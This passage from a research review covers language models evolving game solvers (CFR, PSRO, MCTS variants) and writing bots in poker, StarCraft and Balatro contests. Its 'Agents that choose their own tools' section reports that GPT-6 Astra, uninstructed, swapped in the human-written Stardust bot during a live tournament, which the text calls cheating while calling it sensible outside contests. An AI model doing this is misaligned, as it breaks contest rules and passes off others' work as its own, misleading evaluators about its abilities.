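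$$\sigma^{t+1}(I,a)\propto\max\!\left(0,\;d\,R^{t}(I,a)+\frac{r^{t}(I,a)}{1+t/100}\right)^{1.5}$$

with d now set by the sign of the new total. The fraction counts the latest regret a second time, as a forecast that the next round will resemble this one. The exponent favors the leading action. If two actions score 4 and 1, ordinary regret matching plays them 80% and 20% of the time, and WOP-CFR plays them 89% and 11%.

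Finally, the solver leaves the first 500 rounds out of the average, because early strategies are mostly noise. This change helped the most. Without it, VAD-CFR's exploitability on a typical new game was about 100 times higher.

None of these ideas is entirely new. Discounted CFR, an earlier variant, halves negative totals every round at its usual settings, and other earlier variants used forecasts. The search found a good combination of these ideas and good parameter values, which is much of what human researchers in this area have also done.

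#### Did it hold up on new games?

The core of the method worked on new games, but some of its details did not. On the four games used in the search, the simplified WOP-CFR was about six times as exploitable as VAD-CFR, but on the 14 new games it was about a quarter less exploitable. AlphaEvolve had evidently added components that suited the four search games and were useless or slightly harmful elsewhere. People had to identify and remove them. Li and colleagues conclude that the language model is most useful for proposing ideas that researchers then test and prune.

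The evidence is also narrower than the 15 wins suggest. Many of the new games are larger versions of those used in the search, such as Kuhn poker with four players. The team ran the search once, so another run might have found something better or worse. The 500-round delay looks tailored to a test of 1,000 rounds, and anyone running a different number of rounds would have to choose a new delay. No game had more than 350,000 information sets, far fewer than limit hold'em has. Unlike CFR, neither new solver comes with a proof that it approaches an equilibrium.

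The team also had AlphaEvolve rewrite step 2 of PSRO, which chooses how much weight to give each strategy in the collection. The rewritten version was the least exploitable in 12 of the 18 games. Again, a simpler version did slightly better on the new games. The simpler version compares each strategy's payoff with the average for the whole collection and applies regret matching to the differences.

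#### New versions of tree search

Li and colleagues, much the same team, later evolved MCTS in this way, in the study whose planners lost nearly every game to specialised engines. One part of their system improved the search procedure and another wrote knowledge about particular games. With 50 milliseconds per move, the new search procedures ranked above AlphaZero's rule for choosing moves in 65% of the 50 games used during evolution, 62% of 19 other games designed by people, and 70% of 360 games coded by a language model. These figures are averages over five separate runs, so the result is less likely to be due to chance than the one for CFR.

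The advantage disappeared when trained neural networks evaluated the positions. The new procedures then ranked higher in 53% of 17 games, no better than chance. Since AlphaZero also relies on a trained network for its evaluations, the result suggests that language models have found better ways to search when evaluations are poor, but have not yet improved on the best existing combination of search and evaluation.

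Some of the knowledge written into the programs made play worse. In Leduc, a function that guessed the opponent's cards from earlier actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21. Such guesses help against an ordinary opponent, but a perfect opponent can play deceptively to make them wrong. AlphaEvolve had selected programs for winning games and had not penalized them for being exploitable.

### Contests between written programs

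These methods run many rounds of automated search, but several contests test what a coding agent can write in a short time. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (2025), Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had language models write poker programs in five stages of refinement and play them at six-player tables. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs came first. The better models' programs mostly played a balanced or aggressive style, while the weaker models' programs played more defensively. The entrants played one another, so the ranking doesn't show how any of them would have done against Pluribus.

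*CodeClash* (2025) includes poker among its contests and uses the same game engine. The models start with working code for the deck, the betting rules and the comparison of hands. A person has therefore already specified the game, and the models only have to write the strategy.

Language models seem to write better strategies with practice. In LLM Skirmish, five models wrote scripts for a real-time strategy game and revised them over five rounds after seeing the results. The average win rates of four models rose, by between 6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) and 20% (Claude Opus 4.5). Gemini 3 Pro did not improve, but its first scripts had already won 70% of their games.

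StarCraft provides the best comparison with established programs, because hobbyists and researchers have been writing programs to play it for years. McPheeters's *StarSkirmish Bench* (2026) gives each model an hour to write a program, with three tools for compiling it, playing practice games against chosen opponents, and reporting on the timing, fights and economy of a finished game. The first edition had 50 programs by ten models, nine competitive programs by people, and three simple demonstrations.

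In the second edition, the programs by Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had average win rates of 37 to 39% against the whole roster. That is respectable for an hour's work, but the best human-written programs remain far ahead. McPheeters found that the best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it had played against the seven strongest opponents. The practice may not have caused the higher scores, since better models may just practise more, but the finding suggests that the one-hour limit held the models back. However, the contest uses only three maps, and the human-written programs face harder conditions in their own tournaments.

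In a fast game, a program can respond more quickly than a language model that chooses every move. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* had agents play StarCraft directly in 171 matches, and none rose above beginner level. GPT-6 Astra won all 18 matches it played at its highest reasoning setting, taking about 13 actions a minute. In McPheeters's contest, StarCraft runs at 24 frames a second, and a program can respond on any frame.

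### Agents that choose their own tools

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra replaced its own program with a human-written one during a live StarSkirmish match (Kotzer (2026), *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament*). Its program was struggling against others, including a human-written one called Pluto. The agent then downloaded Stardust, one of the strongest StarCraft programs, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had written in 2020, and entered that instead. McPheeters restored the agent's earlier code and let it continue, and said a few hours later that it could now beat top programs. There are no published win rates for that claim. GPT-6 Astra's 7% win rate against the strongest programs doesn't necessarily contradict it, because that figure comes from the one-hour contest two weeks later.

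The agent cheated in the contest by replacing its own weaker program with a specialist's, Stardust, without being instructed to. Outside a contest, that would often be the sensible choice, and it is what we would expect from a general agent on the tool-calling view. But it isn't evidence about whether the agent could have written Stardust itself.

The card game Balatro is a less clear case. In September 2026, a bot that Jacopo Attolini built on GPT-6 Astra repeatedly beat what players generally consider the hardest combination of deck and difficulty, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake*. The bot uses Python for calculations. Attolini first said that it won reliably, then conceded that this "might be a strong word". Like Slay the Spire, Balatro has no opponent, so the hard part is calculating odds and managing resources.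 Attolini set out to build a Balatro player, so the bot's wins show that a general model can play well with numerical tools, but not that GPT-6 Astra would have built a planner if merely asked to play.

Fu and colleagues' winning entry in the GLEE Competition is a stronger example of a model writing a successful player, because GPT-5.5 revised the entry's code between games, but people still set up the cycle of playing, reviewing and rewriting. A more direct test would give a general agent a computer, an unfamiliar game and no advice about how to play, then record whether it writes a solver and how much the solver improves its play.
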